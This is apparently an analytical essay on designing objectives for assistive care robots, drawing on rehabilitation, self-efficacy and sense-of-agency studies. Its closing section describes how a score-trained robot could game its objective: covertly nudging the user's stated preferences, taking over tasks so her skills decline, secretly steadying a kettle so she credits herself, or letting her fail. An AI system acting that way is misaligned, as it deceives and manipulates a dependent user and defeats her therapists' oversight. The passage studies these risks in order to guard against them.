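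The overall AMPS scores showed little benefit from the chair. Motor scores showed no clear difference, except for that one woman. Process scores were slightly lower with the chair for all six women, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

The chair barely changed the overall scores because it made some parts of each task easier and others harder, and these effects largely cancelled out. The therapist compared 60 pairs of performances. Carrying things went better with the chair in 21 pairs and worse in four, and lifting went better in 15 and worse in one. But getting around the room went worse in 26 pairs and better in seven, because the chair or its brake kept hitting cupboards and door frames.

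The study probably understates what the chair can do. The women had to be able to do every task safely without it, so the comparison left out tasks they could manage only with the chair. With six people, the study also can't show how common each pattern is. Two of the six later returned their chairs because the chairs didn't suit them. Several reported that the municipality had granted the chair after a phone call, without a home visit.

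The trade between time and effort matters for an option-count objective because it can reverse a ranking. Suppose a woman has six hours and six units of energy in a day, and five possible activities. Without the chair, each activity takes an hour and a half and three units of energy. With the chair, each takes two hours and two units.

| | Old way | With the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Activities that fit her time | 4 | 3 |
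| Day plans, counting time only | 31 | 26 |
| Activities that fit her energy | 2 | 3 |
| Day plans, counting time and energy | 16 | 26 |

A robot that measured only time would take her chair away. Designers are most likely to make this mistake because task times are easy to log and energy isn't. Her ratings from 0 to 10 are also an imprecise measure of energy. They don't show how many such tasks she can do in a day, and she may have half as much energy on a Monday as on a Tuesday.

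### Twelve wheelchair users and a robot arm

The closest test to Ruth's kitchen took place in a laboratory in Pittsburgh. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people to do two tasks with a robot arm clamped to a table. One was to open a cabinet, take out a cup, fill it and bring it to their face. The other was to make popcorn, in ten steps from dispensing the kernels to closing the microwave.

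Participants did each task under manual control and under shared control. Under manual control, they steered with a two-axis joystick, so they had to switch between four modes with a button: moving the arm horizontally, moving it vertically and rolling the wrist, tilting the wrist, and working the gripper. Under shared control, they steered the arm roughly towards an object with a printed tag. A circle then appeared on a touchscreen, and when they tapped it, the software did the delicate part of the task.

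Success meant finishing a step within five minutes. These were the steps in which at least one kind of control had trouble:

| Step | Manual control | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the cabinet | 39% | over 90% |
| Pouring kernels into the jug | 78% | over 90% |
| Grasping the lid | 65% | 87.5% |
| Placing the lid on the jug | 56.5% | 66.7% |
| Opening the microwave | over 90% | 83.3% |

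A cabinet door swings in an arc, so people using the joystick had to keep switching between moving the arm and turning the wrist. Several tried moving only the arm, and the door bounced back. The microwave was the exception in the opposite direction. Some participants grew impatient and interrupted the software while it was lining up the arm. Bright sunlight once hid the tag from the camera, and once the software planned a path that would have hit the table.

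Participants also reported a lower workload under shared control. Their median NASA-TLX score was 22.5 for the drinking task, compared with 40.4 under manual control, and 24.6 compared with 50.4 for the popcorn task. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019). After Styler and colleagues corrected for testing six scales at once, none showed a significant difference by itself, so the study doesn't show whether shared control reduced mental effort, physical effort or frustration.

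A count of reachable outcomes would miss nearly all of this, since the cup was reachable under both kinds of control. Goal-attainment power would capture the cabinet door, but not the difference between 22.5 and 40.4 when someone gets her drink both times.

Fatigue changed the design of the experiment. Each participant was originally meant to do everything in one six-hour session, with the tasks and controls in random order. The first five participants became so tired that the researchers set their data aside, shortened the tasks and split the session into two visits of up to three hours. They also put shared control first every time, to simplify the training. Practice should then have helped manual control, which makes the advantage of shared control more convincing. But participants were also more tired during the manual trials, which could have raised their workload ratings. Because the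 order was fixed, the effects of practice and fatigue can't be separated.

### Why five of the twelve preferred the joystick

On these figures, one might expect nearly everyone to choose shared control. Six participants did. Five preferred the joystick, and one liked both.

Those who chose shared control said they didn't have to think through each step, and that it would help with repetitive jobs or when they were tired or distracted. One said this mattered on days when he wasn't feeling his best. Shared control also suited precise movements like pouring.

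Those who chose the joystick cited flexibility and a greater sense of control, which effort scores don't measure. Some found manual control more reliable, because the software sometimes couldn't find a path and left them waiting. Others wanted the practice. Several tried to "beat" the software by finishing faster on their own, which suggests that the difficulty was part of the appeal for them.

The participants were all beginners, and a few hours in a laboratory are a poor guide to what they would prefer after long-term use at home. One participant expected the novelty of the joystick to wear off and could imagine preferring the software for tasks such as getting a drink for a visiting friend. Ruth might well agree on a Thursday. Others suggested steering by hand until the arm was close to an object, then leaving the tedious last part to the software.

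Nine of the 12 people interviewed said they would try a task with the arm before asking a caregiver, particularly when they were alone or help was hard to get. But one said they would choose the caregiver if one was in the room, because "it's just the time thing". Another named dressing and bathing as the two biggest challenges and didn't think any machine could help with them, so for that person, at least, cutting two hours to 15 minutes still requires a human aide.

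### When a robot should leave some of the work undone

In therapy, effort is often the purpose, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as something to minimise. A person who has had a stroke practises reaching because the attempt itself may help her regain the movement. If a robot carries her arm to the target, she may make very little effort herself.

Patients don't have to be lazy for this to happen. Therapy researchers call it slackening: when a movement succeeds with less effort, the nervous system tends to put in less next time. David Reinkensmeyer's group at the University of California, Irvine, has modelled it with a rule of roughly this form:

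$$u_{\text{next}} = f\,u + g\,e$$

Here $u$ is the force the patient contributes on one attempt, and $e$ is the error, or how far the total force falls short of what the movement needs. $g$ sets how strongly she corrects for the error. $f$ is slightly below one, so without an error to correct, she contributes slightly less force on each attempt. Suppose $f$ is 0.9 and a robot makes up the whole shortfall at once. The error is then zero, and after ten attempts she contributes only 35% of the force she began with. The robot has to supply the rest, and an observer watching only her hand could not see the decline.

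"Assist-as-needed" control is meant to prevent this. In one version, the robot follows the same rule as the patient but reduces its force faster than she does. Suppose both correct with $g = 0.5$, she keeps 0.9 of her force from one attempt to the next, and the robot keeps 0.8 of its own. She ends up supplying about 59% of the force needed and the robot 29%, so the movement falls 12% short. This remaining error is deliberate because it keeps her working. If the robot kept all of its force instead, it would end up supplying all the force needed. Other versions push only when the patient's hand strays outside a corridor around the intended path.

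The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that robot therapy improves recovery is less encouraging. In RATULS, a British trial published in 2019, 770 people with arm weakness after a stroke received robot training, the same amount of extra therapy from a person, or usual care alone. The trial used MIT-Manus robots, which can adjust their help to the patient. After three months, 44% of the robot group had reached their target for arm function, compared with 50% of the group given extra human therapy and 42% of the usual-care group. Neither kind of extra training was significantly better than usual care. The trial didn't compare adjustable help with constant help, so it doesn't show whether preventing slackening affects what patients can later do at home.

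Recovery isn't the only reason to keep some effort. *Caregiver perspectives on meaningful change in the vineland adaptive behavior scales* asked 11 people who look after children with a rare inherited disease about small gains in everyday skills. They valued a child putting on a shirt or shoes without help, even though it took longer, partly because the child could do it in their own way and time. Adults may feel the same about doing things themselves. Eric, a student who walks with splints and a walker, says in *Adaptation Strategies in Students with Motor Functional Diversity* that everything takes more force that way, but "I prefer complexity than comfort".

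Counting the day plans that fit within a budget of time and strength would miss the value Eric finds in walking. It would favor having a robot push him in a wheelchair, because that would leave him time and strength for something else. A robot guided by the same count would take the coffee pot out of Ruth's hands if that saved four minutes. She may be glad of the help on a bad day, or when her emails are waiting, but resent it when pouring the coffee is the part of the afternoon she looks forward to. The arm's log of times and movements would not show which kind of day it was, so the designers would have to give her a way to say how much of the work she wants to keep.

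## Self-efficacy and the sense of control

Even on a Thursday when Ruth has time and strength to spare, she may be so sure she'll scald herself again that she gives her friends juice from the fridge. Counting only the plans that fit her time and energy doesn't help here, because a belief about herself stops her.

### Bandura's theory

In *Self-efficacy*, Bandura (1977) distinguished two beliefs. An outcome expectation is the belief that an action will lead to a result. An efficacy expectation is "the conviction that one can successfully execute the behavior required". Ruth knows that tilting a full kettle over a cup will fill the cup, but she doubts that she can tilt the kettle. Explaining how coffee is made won't remove that doubt.

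Efficacy expectations affect whether people attempt something, how hard they work at it and how long they keep going when it goes badly. People who give up early on a frightening but fairly safe activity miss the experience that would show them it is safe, so their fear can last for years. Bandura also set limits on the theory. Confidence can't replace a missing skill, and people leave many things undone that they are certain they could do, because they have no reason to do them. Ruth's fondue set is an example of the second limit.

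In this theory, self-efficacy has four sources. The most influential is mastery, which means having done the task before. Successes raise self-efficacy and repeated failures lower it, especially early ones, but an occasional failure does little harm once confidence is strong. The second source is watching others, so Ruth might gain confidence from seeing someone with a similar injury pour. The third is persuasion, such as a therapist telling her that she can manage. The fourth is her physical state, since she may take a pounding heart as a sign that she is about to fail.

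Bandura ranked mastery first partly because of research on phobias, in which people who faced what they feared improved more than people who only imagined facing it. Frightened people won't simply do what they dread, so therapists helped them succeed by demonstrating the task, breaking it into steps, doing it with them and using protective aids. Ruth could start with cold water in a half-full kettle, with a guard around the cup. The therapist would later remove the guard, because otherwise Ruth might credit it for her success instead of her own ability.

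Doubt can also make a person worse at the task itself. Bandura (1982), in *Self efficacy mechanism in human agency*, argued that people who judge themselves incapable focus on their failings and possible mishaps instead of on what they are doing. A robot that calculates Ruth's chance of success from the strength of the gripper and the weight of the kettle would leave out the effect of doubt.

### Older people who are afraid of falling

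To show that belief by itself limits activity, researchers have to compare people with the same physical ability but different beliefs. The largest body of evidence concerns fear of falling. In a Belgian survey, *Fear of falling and associated activity restriction in older people*, nearly 60% of participants were afraid of falling, and a third restricted their activities because of it. But people who are afraid may also be frail, and these figures don't separate the effects of fear from those of frailty.

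Liu, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Fear of falling is as important as multiple previous falls*, followed 864 older Americans who had no limitations in daily activities at the start. Those who worried about falling developed limitations in mobility at 1.79 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.24). The ratios were 1.39 for household activities and 1.25 for self-care. These figures are adjusted for earlier falls, chronic illness, depression and several other differences, but not for measured balance or walking, so some participants may have worried because they could feel themselves getting unsteady. Liu and colleagues also counted using equipment as a limitation, even when the person had no difficulty, so someone who bought a walking stick out of worry and still went out as often as before would count as limited.

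Researchers who measured both fear and physical function found that fear had less effect on activity. Delbaere, Close and colleagues (2010), in *Determinants of disparities between perceived and physiological risk of falling*, tested the vision, reactions, leg strength and balance of 500 people in Sydney aged 70 to 90. They called 54 people "anxious" because their physical risk of falling was low but they thought it was high. Another 144 had a low risk and judged it correctly. The anxious group rated themselves as more disabled than this second group, but reported just as much planned exercise and everyday activity, about 32 hours a week of the latter in both groups.

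Jansen, Klenk and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Functional Risk and Fear of Falling*, sorted 294 older people in a similar way and counted their steps with a sensor for a week:

| | Little fear | Much fear |
|---|---|---|
| Good physical function | 6,335 steps a day | 5,782 steps a day |
| Poor physical function | 4,851 steps a day | 4,627 steps a day |

Physical function made a clear difference to walking, and fear made a small difference that could be due to chance. Step counts are a crude measure, though, because a frightened woman could walk 5,700 steps a day around her own flat and never go to the market.

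The fear is not always mistaken. In the year after Delbaere and colleagues' tests, 39% of the anxious group had an injurious fall or at least two other falls, compared with 20% of the group with low risk and little fear. The anxious group may have known something that the main tests missed, since they also made more errors on a separate balance task. Or fear may have made them move less safely, a direct route to falls proposed in *The perceived control model of falling*. Overconfidence is also common. In *Identifying subtypes and determinants of fall risk perception in older adults*, a study of 468 people who had recently left hospital, 46% underestimated their risk and 23% overestimated it. An assistant that encouraged everyone would therefore encourage many people who should be more careful.

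### Confidence in a wheelchair

Wheelchair users are closer to Ruth's situation because their confidence concerns a device. The questionnaire *WheelCon P Version 2.0* (2012) asks users of power wheelchairs to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they are in a series of difficult situations. Its instructions define confidence as belief in one's ability to do each thing "independently". Ruth may be completely sure of getting up a steep ramp when her aide walks behind her, but that confidence does not count toward her score.

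Sakakibara (2013), in *Towards an understanding of self-efficacy with using a manual wheelchair*, studied 124 wheelchair users aged 50 or over. More confident users took part in activities more often and moved about over a wider area, even after adjusting for other differences. *Exploratory Validation of a Multidimensional Power Wheelchair Outcomes Toolkit* (2015) reports similar links among 128 users of power wheelchairs. By Bandura's account, confidence should lead people to go out more, and going out should make them more confident, but neither study can show the direction of the effect because both measured everything at about the same time.

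Researchers can raise people's confidence in a trial and measure what follows. In *Pilot study of a peer-led wheelchair training program to improve self-efficacy*, Best, Miller and colleagues (2015) gave 16 people six 90-minute sessions with a trainer who also used a wheelchair, working on goals the participants had chosen. Twelve others got no training. The trained group ended up 1.4 standard deviations more confident than the untrained group (a Cohen's d of 1.4, where 0.8 is usually considered large). They also gained in what they could do with the chair (1.3) and in what they did with it (1.0). But the groups did not differ significantly in how far afield they went or in how satisfied they were with their participation.

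A later trial of a similar programme, with 40 older wheelchair users, had nearly the opposite result. Its comparison group attended six sessions of talks by professionals, a tougher test than a comparison with no training. Confidence didn't rise significantly more in the trained group, but that group used their skills more (d = 0.72) and were more satisfied with their participation (d = 0.82), and these gains were still present six months later.

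In one trial, confidence rose but participation did not change. In the other, people became more satisfied with their participation even though their confidence had not risen. These results fit poorly with the idea that low confidence is the main thing keeping people from the activities they want. Both trials were small enough to miss real effects, and a few weeks may be too short for a more confident person to rebuild a social life. Still, a designer who made Ruth more confident could not assume that this would change what she does on Thursdays.

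### Asking what a device has done to its user

The Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices Scale (PIADS), which Day and Jutai developed in Canada in the 1990s, covers more than confidence. It lists 26 words and phrases, and the user rates the device's effect on each from −3 (decrease) to +3 (increase), with 0 for no effect. Twelve items, including "capability" and "efficiency", form a competence score. Eight items, including "self-confidence", "sense of control" and "embarrassment", form a self-esteem score. An increase in embarrassment counts against the device. The other six items, including "eagerness to try new things" and "ability to take advantage of opportunities", form an adaptability score.

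Ruth could use the PIADS to report that an arm gets the coffee made but embarrasses her in front of her friends. In a study described in *Proceedings of the 4th IPLeiria's International Health Congress* (2018), 30 powered wheelchair users were interviewed using the PIADS and a separate questionnaire on satisfaction with the chair.

The adaptability items come closest to what people who count options want to measure, but they measure how the user feels about opportunities. Ruth could rate the reach robot +3 for opportunities on the day it arrived, before she had fetched anything with it. The items are also general, so her therapist couldn't tell from a low self-confidence score that the kettle is the problem.

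### Choice and control in care homes

In the 1970s psychologists tested what happens when people in institutions get a little more control over their days. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) describes an experiment in a Connecticut nursing home. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, and told those on another that the staff were responsible for them. The first group could choose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. For the second group, staff handed out the plants, watered them, and assigned the film night. Three weeks later, staff rated 93% of the first group as improved and 71% of the second as more debilitated.

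Rodin and Langer went back after 18 months. Seven of the 47 people in the responsibility group had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group (30%). Textbooks have repeated this result for decades, often without the correction that Rodin and Langer published in 1978. They had miscalculated the significance test, and the difference in deaths was not significant at the usual 5% level.

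A bigger problem with the design is that the researchers assigned each treatment to one whole floor, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. With only two floors, no statistical test can rule out that a kinder head nurse on one of them produced the results. The same entry lists 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%. A later experiment, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, gave one group of residents a similar message and real opportunities for choice, but each of its groups had only 14 people.

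Schulz's experiment, also from 1976, had a better design because it assigned individuals at random. It divided about 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups, and students visited three of the groups for roughly two months, until the study ended. Residents in the first group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. The second group had no say but knew the times in advance, the third got unannounced visits, and the fourth got none. The first two groups did better than the other two.

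Schulz and Hanusa (1978) followed the residents for another three and a half years. The people who had benefited declined steeply in health and zest for life, while the other two groups stayed about the same. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents had learned to see themselves as running their own lives, whereas Schulz's had controlled one pleasant thing that then disappeared. With about ten people in a group, chance could explain much of the decline. But the possibility that losing control may harm people matters to anyone who lends Ruth an assistive arm for a six-month trial, or sells her one that stops working when the maker closes down.

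Margret Baltes and colleagues studied how care homes make people dependent by recording what residents did and how staff responded. When a resident waited for help with washing or dressing, somebody usually came, helped and talked. When a resident managed alone, staff mostly took no notice, so lonely residents had a good reason to wait for help. The observations were consistent across several homes, and when the researchers trained staff to respond to independent behaviour, residents did more for themselves. These results have held up better than the finding about deaths. But Baltes didn't conclude that dependence is always a failure, since some residents let others dress them to save strength for things they cared about more, as Ruth does.

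A robot can produce the same pattern even if it offers no company. If Ruth's robotic arm takes over whenever she hesitates, hesitating becomes the quickest way to finish, and she gets less of the practice that would build her confidence.

### Ten possible activities and three attempts

Suppose Ruth's arm would let her succeed at ten activities, but she believes she can't do seven of them and tries only the other three. The option-count formulas give different answers about how well off she is.

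Empowerment depends on the best pattern of action open to her, so it is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. Effective empowerment depends on what she does. If she does the three activities equally often, it is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Goal-attainment power could match either figure or fall between them, depending on the robot's model of her behaviour. Under a model in which she attempts whatever she wants, the score is 3.32 bits. Under one in which she attempts a feared activity one time in five when she wants it, each of the seven feared activities adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the sum, giving a score of $\log_2 3.28$, or 1.71 bits.

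Rehabilitation researchers will recognise the gap between ten and three as a gap between capacity and performance, if capacity includes the robot's help. On one wheelchair questionnaire, people report both what they can do (capacity) and what they actually do (performance). In *Feasibility of the trial procedures for a randomized controlled trial*, one group of older users averaged 67 out of 100 for capacity and 46 for performance at the start of the trial, and the other averaged 76 and 56. Lack of confidence is only one possible reason for a gap of about 20 points. Another is lack of need, since someone who can get up a kerb rarely has to if they live on a flat street.

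An assistant that maximises empowerment would not treat Ruth's situation as a problem. Helping her practise with the kettle would leave her empowerment at 3.32 bits. Adding an eleventh activity that she was also afraid of would raise it to 3.46, so the assistant would keep adding activities she fears.

Effective empowerment is better here, because her score rises from 1.58 to 2 bits if practice gets her to use a fourth activity as often as the other three. But the assistant could also raise the score by steering her. Suppose she makes coffee eight times in ten and does two other things once each, which scores 0.92 bits. If the arm became slow and irritating whenever she tried to make coffee, she might do all three equally often, and the score would rise to 1.58 even though she was getting less of what she liked.

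Spoken suggestions could have a larger effect. Suppose the robot suggests one of the ten activities at random every hour, and Ruth always goes along with it out of politeness. One line in the software determines whether the robot's description of the world includes what it said to her. If the suggestion is left out, her actions look varied and effective, and she scores the full 3.32 bits, as if she were choosing freely. If it is included, her action is completely predictable from it, and she scores zero, as if she were following orders.

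### The experience of having done it

Unlike self-efficacy, the sense of agency is the experience of having caused something, felt during the action or just after it. Ruth can have either without the other. With a highly automated arm, she may be certain that she can get coffee by pressing a button but feel that the arm made it. If she pours by hand and spills coffee on the counter, she may feel entirely responsible and be surer than ever that she can't pour.

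A leading theory, the comparator model, holds that people compare what they expected from an action with what they perceive, and that a noticeable mismatch weakens the sense of agency. Researchers usually measure the sense of agency by questionnaire. Some instead infer it from "intentional binding", people's tendency to judge the delay between an action and its effect as shorter when they caused the effect themselves.

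According to *Control Without Control* (2026), most earlier research on assistive robots that decide when and how to act has focused on making them work and testing their performance, with much less attention to whether users feel in control. The evidence engineers have collected on this is often incidental. For example, Du and colleagues' survey of spacecraft players included one statement about control, and some of Styler and colleagues' participants mentioned control when explaining why they preferred the joystick.

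Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied it directly. They recruited 24 people from a general pool at their university and had them steer a robot arm to objects with a joystick. Software mixed each person's command with its own:

$$a_{\text{output}} = \alpha\, a_{\text{robot}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{user}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the person chose the direction of movement, and at $\alpha = 1$ the software did. The arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick, so they could start and stop it even at full automation.

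In the first part, participants reached for a small can at preset levels of automation without knowing the level. They then rated statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw". Agreement fell as automation rose. Most of the drop came in the middle of the range, with no significant difference between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. Paths got shorter as automation rose, and people reported more agency when the path was longer (r = 0.52). That correlation pools all automation levels, so it doesn't show that an efficient path in itself reduces people's sense of agency. In some highly automated trials, the path was nearly direct and the average agency rating was still above neutral.

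In the second part, participants set $\alpha$ themselves with a dial. The dial started at 0.5, and its average setting was at or near 0.5 in about 54% of the 192 trials. Participants ran about 20% of trials close to full automation and 5% with none. In two thirds of trials, they never touched the dial after the movement began. Collier and colleagues suspect that the starting value influenced people and that the dial took too much attention to use while steering. The dial results are therefore weak evidence of how much automation people want. Ruth, who has weak hands and steers with one joystick, would find a second control even harder to use.

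Asking for ratings every few seconds is impractical, so Collier and colleagues proposed instead using the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm takes, which a robot could calculate as it moves. If Ruth pushes straight ahead and the software commands a move to the left, the angle is 18° at $\alpha = 0.25$, 45° at 0.5 and 72° at 0.75. If the software's command matches hers, the angle is zero at every level. In the experiment, ratings were lower when the average angle was larger.

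The proxy fits the comparator model and suggests that people mind the robot contradicting them. But Collier and colleagues derived it from the same trials that showed the effect of automation, and automation itself tends to widen the angle. They have not yet used the proxy to control a robot. They expect it to capture at most the immediate feeling of agency, not a person's considered judgment of who did what. An arm that minimised the angle would also follow a slip of Ruth's hand and pour the water beside the cup.

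### Who is controlling the robot

Collier and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to disabled users, and they cite earlier studies that included disabled participants. In a three-week study by Kim and colleagues (2012), people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm under either manual or fully automated control. Automation took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) asked people with mobility impairments about a feeding robot. Collier and colleagues say these participants tended to prefer versions that took more effort and gave them more control. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded more modestly that participants did not prefer a partly automated robot to one with little automation.

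Automation may compare more favourably after longer use at home. By the last day of the trial in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, shared control was faster than steering alone, scored higher on usability and required no more work.

Automation is also only one of the ways in which a user can lose control. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four versions of a household robot to 21 people aged 18 to 34 and asked how much agency they would feel with each. These are the ratings that their statistical model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5:

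| Who decides what the robot does | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user, by remote control | 3.4 |
| The user, by teaching it in advance | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer's software | 1.5 |
| A hired operator, by remote control | 1.4 |

Although it worked by itself, the robot that the user had taught scored well above the one steered by a hired human. If participants trusted the operator, the human-steered robot's predicted score rose to 2.6. For Ruth, this would favour an arm that learns how she likes her coffee made over one that comes programmed with a recipe.

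Preferences also depended on what could go wrong. Most people wanted a robot that worked by itself to water plants and fetch the post, but they overwhelmingly wanted to steer it when it brought medicine or made a snack for a child with allergies. Some ranked the remote-controlled robot lower because they doubted that they could control it well, so low self-efficacy can lead a person to turn down the robot that would give her the most agency. The participants had only watched a 90-second video and imagined living with the robot. Eighteen of the 21 were women, and most had some college education.

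### When help makes people feel more in control

More automation sometimes strengthens the sense of agency instead of weakening it, as in four studies that Collier and colleagues cite. In one of them (Ueda et al., 2021), people's sense of agency rose with the level of automation until the computer was doing about 90% of the work, then fell. The comparator model is consistent with both effects, because help can reduce the mismatch a person notices by bringing the outcome closer to what they intended, or increase it by sending the arm along a path they didn't choose.

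Designers can also change the controls without changing the automation. *MESSPa* (2026) describes a shoulder pad for people using an extra robot arm that can be worn or detached. The pad lets them steer the detached arm by moving their body and gives them feedback through a balloon. People using the pad reported more agency over the arm than people who steered it with a keyboard (p = 0.017), but no stronger feeling that it belonged to their body. Since the pad changed both the steering and the feedback, the comparison doesn't show which helped.

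If a balloon can strengthen the feeling of control, that feeling may be a poor guide to how much control a person has. In 1975 Langer sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers and later offered to buy them back. Those who had chosen their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. A robot rewarded for Ruth's ratings of control would have an incentive to give her choices that don't affect the outcome. For example, it could let her hold a joystick connected to nothing, as long as the arm went roughly where she was pushing.

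Option-count objectives are useful here because a disconnected joystick doesn't increase empowerment, even if holding it feels good. They would also reveal the opposite mistake, in which a person has real influence but doesn't notice it.

Arguably, the feeling of control is usually well founded and also matters in its own right to someone who lives with the machine every day. That seems right for most of Ruth's afternoon. But Inoue and colleagues (2017) found that people credited themselves with improvements a computer had produced, even when they knew it was helping. If the software steadies the kettle and Ruth believes that she did, she will be more confident the next time she pours, even if the software is switched off.

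## Writing and testing an objective for a care robot

Whoever programs Ruth's arm has to settle the disagreements about value, effort and self-efficacy in code. Four designs cover most of the possibilities. They differ mainly in how much Ruth has to tell the robot and what happens to the things she doesn't mention.

### Four designs

A pure option count uses models that the designers supply and needs no input from the person receiving care. It protects options that she has forgotten about or given up on. But it fails when a few outcomes matter to her far more than the rest, when getting what she wants means giving up other options, and when she is too tired or frightened to use the options she can reach.

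A weighted count starts with an interview. Ruth names activities and rates their importance, and the robot maximises

$$V = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

where $w_i$ is the importance of activity $i$ and $p_i$ is the chance that it gets done when she wants it. The robot now earns more for coffee than for light bulbs. But anything she leaves out has a weight of zero, so the robot would lose nothing by stacking boxes in front of the wrapping paper. Adaptive preferences are a problem too, because people rarely name what they have stopped hoping for.

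To protect the options Ruth leaves out, designers could keep the weighted sum and add a floor below which the option count may not fall. A floor on the total is too weak, because the robot could move the pill box out of reach and keep the count up by putting a seventh white mug within reach. A floor on each item works better, so that Ruth can still reach everything she could reach before unless she agrees to lose it. The floor should also restrict only the robot. If Ruth gives away half the contents of the high cupboard, the robot should help her pack even though her count falls. A floor set on the first day protects almost nothing for someone who lives where staff lock the kitchen, so somebody has to ask what that person could reach in an ordinary home.

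User-set assistance has no learned objective. Ruth decides for each task how much the arm does. Nanavati and colleagues, who reviewed 87 papers on physically assistive robots, describe a drinking aid that can move towards the user's face only while the user keeps facing it. The home robot in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* followed its planned route between rooms only while the user signalled "forward", and his steering overrode the route if the two conflicted. This design needs controls that Ruth can work and attention that she can spare. It protects her say from moment to moment, but it does nothing for a person who never thinks to ask. Many people also leave settings alone, as most of Collier and colleagues' participants did with their dial once the arm was moving. The factory setting then acts as an objective, even though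 nobody chose it for that purpose.

### Three policies for one kitchen

The numbers below are an illustration. They are invented to show how the measures can come apart. Suppose Ruth has chosen three activities: making coffee for friends (importance 10), picking up her phone when it falls (9) and watering the plants (7). Her arm could follow any of three policies:

- **Open access** puts sixty outcomes within her reach, including these three, and leaves all the steering to her.
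- **Help on request** waits for her to start one of the three activities, then helps with the hard parts.
- **Doing it for her** means that the arm carries out the three activities by itself, on a schedule or when its camera detects a fallen phone.

The first row of the table counts the outcomes that depend on something Ruth does. The second applies the formula above. Each activity has a 0.5 chance of success under open access and a 0.9 chance with help. When the arm works alone, the chances are 0.9 for the coffee, 0.5 for the phone, which the camera often misses, and 1 for the plants. The third row starts with ten units of effort for the day and subtracts the effort she uses on the coffee, phone and plants, in that order. The last row averages the chance that she will start each activity herself when she wants it done.

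| | Open access | Help on request | Doing it for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option count | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| Importance-weighted attainment | (10 + 9 + 7) × 0.5 = 13 | (10 + 9 + 7) × 0.9 = 23.4 | 10 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.5 + 7 × 1 = 20.5 |
| Effort left over | 10 − (5 + 4 + 4) = −3 | 10 − (3 + 2 + 2) = 3 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Chance that she will try | (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.4 | (0.7 + 0.9 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.8 | (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.1 |

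No two rows put the policies in the same order. Open access has the highest count, but Ruth would run out of strength before she finished the three things she cares about. Small changes can also alter the order within a row. If the camera caught the phone nine times in ten, doing it for her would score 24.1 in the second row and rank above help on request.

A designer might want to combine the rows. An activity that Ruth never starts doesn't get done, so it seems reasonable to multiply its importance by the chance that she starts it and the chance that it then succeeds:

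- Open access: 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 5.1
- Help on request: 10 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 18.6
- Doing it for her: still 20.5, because nothing depends on her starting

Doing it for Ruth, which leaves her with nothing to do, now ranks first. If she says that the coffee counts only when she makes it, that policy loses 9 points and drops to 11.5, far behind help on request. No one could detect this reversal from a log of finished cups.

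A robot that maximized a pure count would choose open access, and one that maximized a weighted count would choose help on request. The floor would rule out doing it for Ruth only if that took something away from her, for instance if the arm did not respond to her joystick while it was busy. Ruth herself might mix the policies and have the robot water the plants alone but only help with the coffee. For an adult who can say what she wants, the best of these designs therefore seems to be a combination in which named activities set the robot's priorities, an item-by-item floor protects the rest, and she decides how much the arm does in each activity.

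### How a robot could game the added terms

A robot that learns from a score will tend to find whatever raises it, including things its designers didn't intend. Suppose picking up the phone works only half the time and so earns 4.5 points. If the robot could get Ruth to care as much about having the radio on, it would earn 9, because it can turn the radio on every time. It wouldn't need to plan this, since learning would reinforce a habit of suggesting the radio if that raised the score.

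*The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) includes covert nudging among the ways robots can interfere with people's decisions. It counts a robot's action as paternalistic if the action is meant to benefit the user and the user either doesn't know its aim or doesn't want it. By that definition, even nudging Ruth towards something good for her would be paternalistic if she didn't know the robot's aim.

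The robot should therefore have no part in the interview. A therapist who doesn't work for the manufacturer can ask Ruth what matters to her and fix the ratings for the next few months, so that the robot's score doesn't rise if she changes her mind. The robot should also plan no further than the end of that period, or it could raise its later score by influencing her answers at the next interview. Interviews need to be most frequent early on, since Phillips and Zhao found high rates of abandonment of assistive devices in the first year. At each interview, the therapist could ask about activities that have dropped off Ruth's list and compare them with a log of what the robot suggested.

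Saved effort is even easier to exploit, because the robot can raise that score just by taking over. As Ruth steers less, she gets worse at steering and needs more help, which raises the robot's score further. Designers can reduce the risk with separate settings for therapy and daily living. In the therapy setting, the arm would leave some of the work to Ruth, as assist-as-needed control does, and the therapist would judge the arm by what she can do without it. In the daily setting, it would save whatever effort she wants to save. Only Ruth should be able to switch between them. If she agrees to try the old controls once a month, she will notice when a skill is slipping and can decide whether she minds.

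A robot rewarded for Ruth's confidence could praise her whatever happened, or secretly steady the kettle and let her think she had managed alone. Rewarding accurate confidence would create a worse incentive, because if she expected to succeed in only two of ten attempts, the robot could make her estimate accurate by letting her fail. It seems safer to leave confidence out of the score. Ruth and her therapist can still track it, and the robot can tell her when it has helped.

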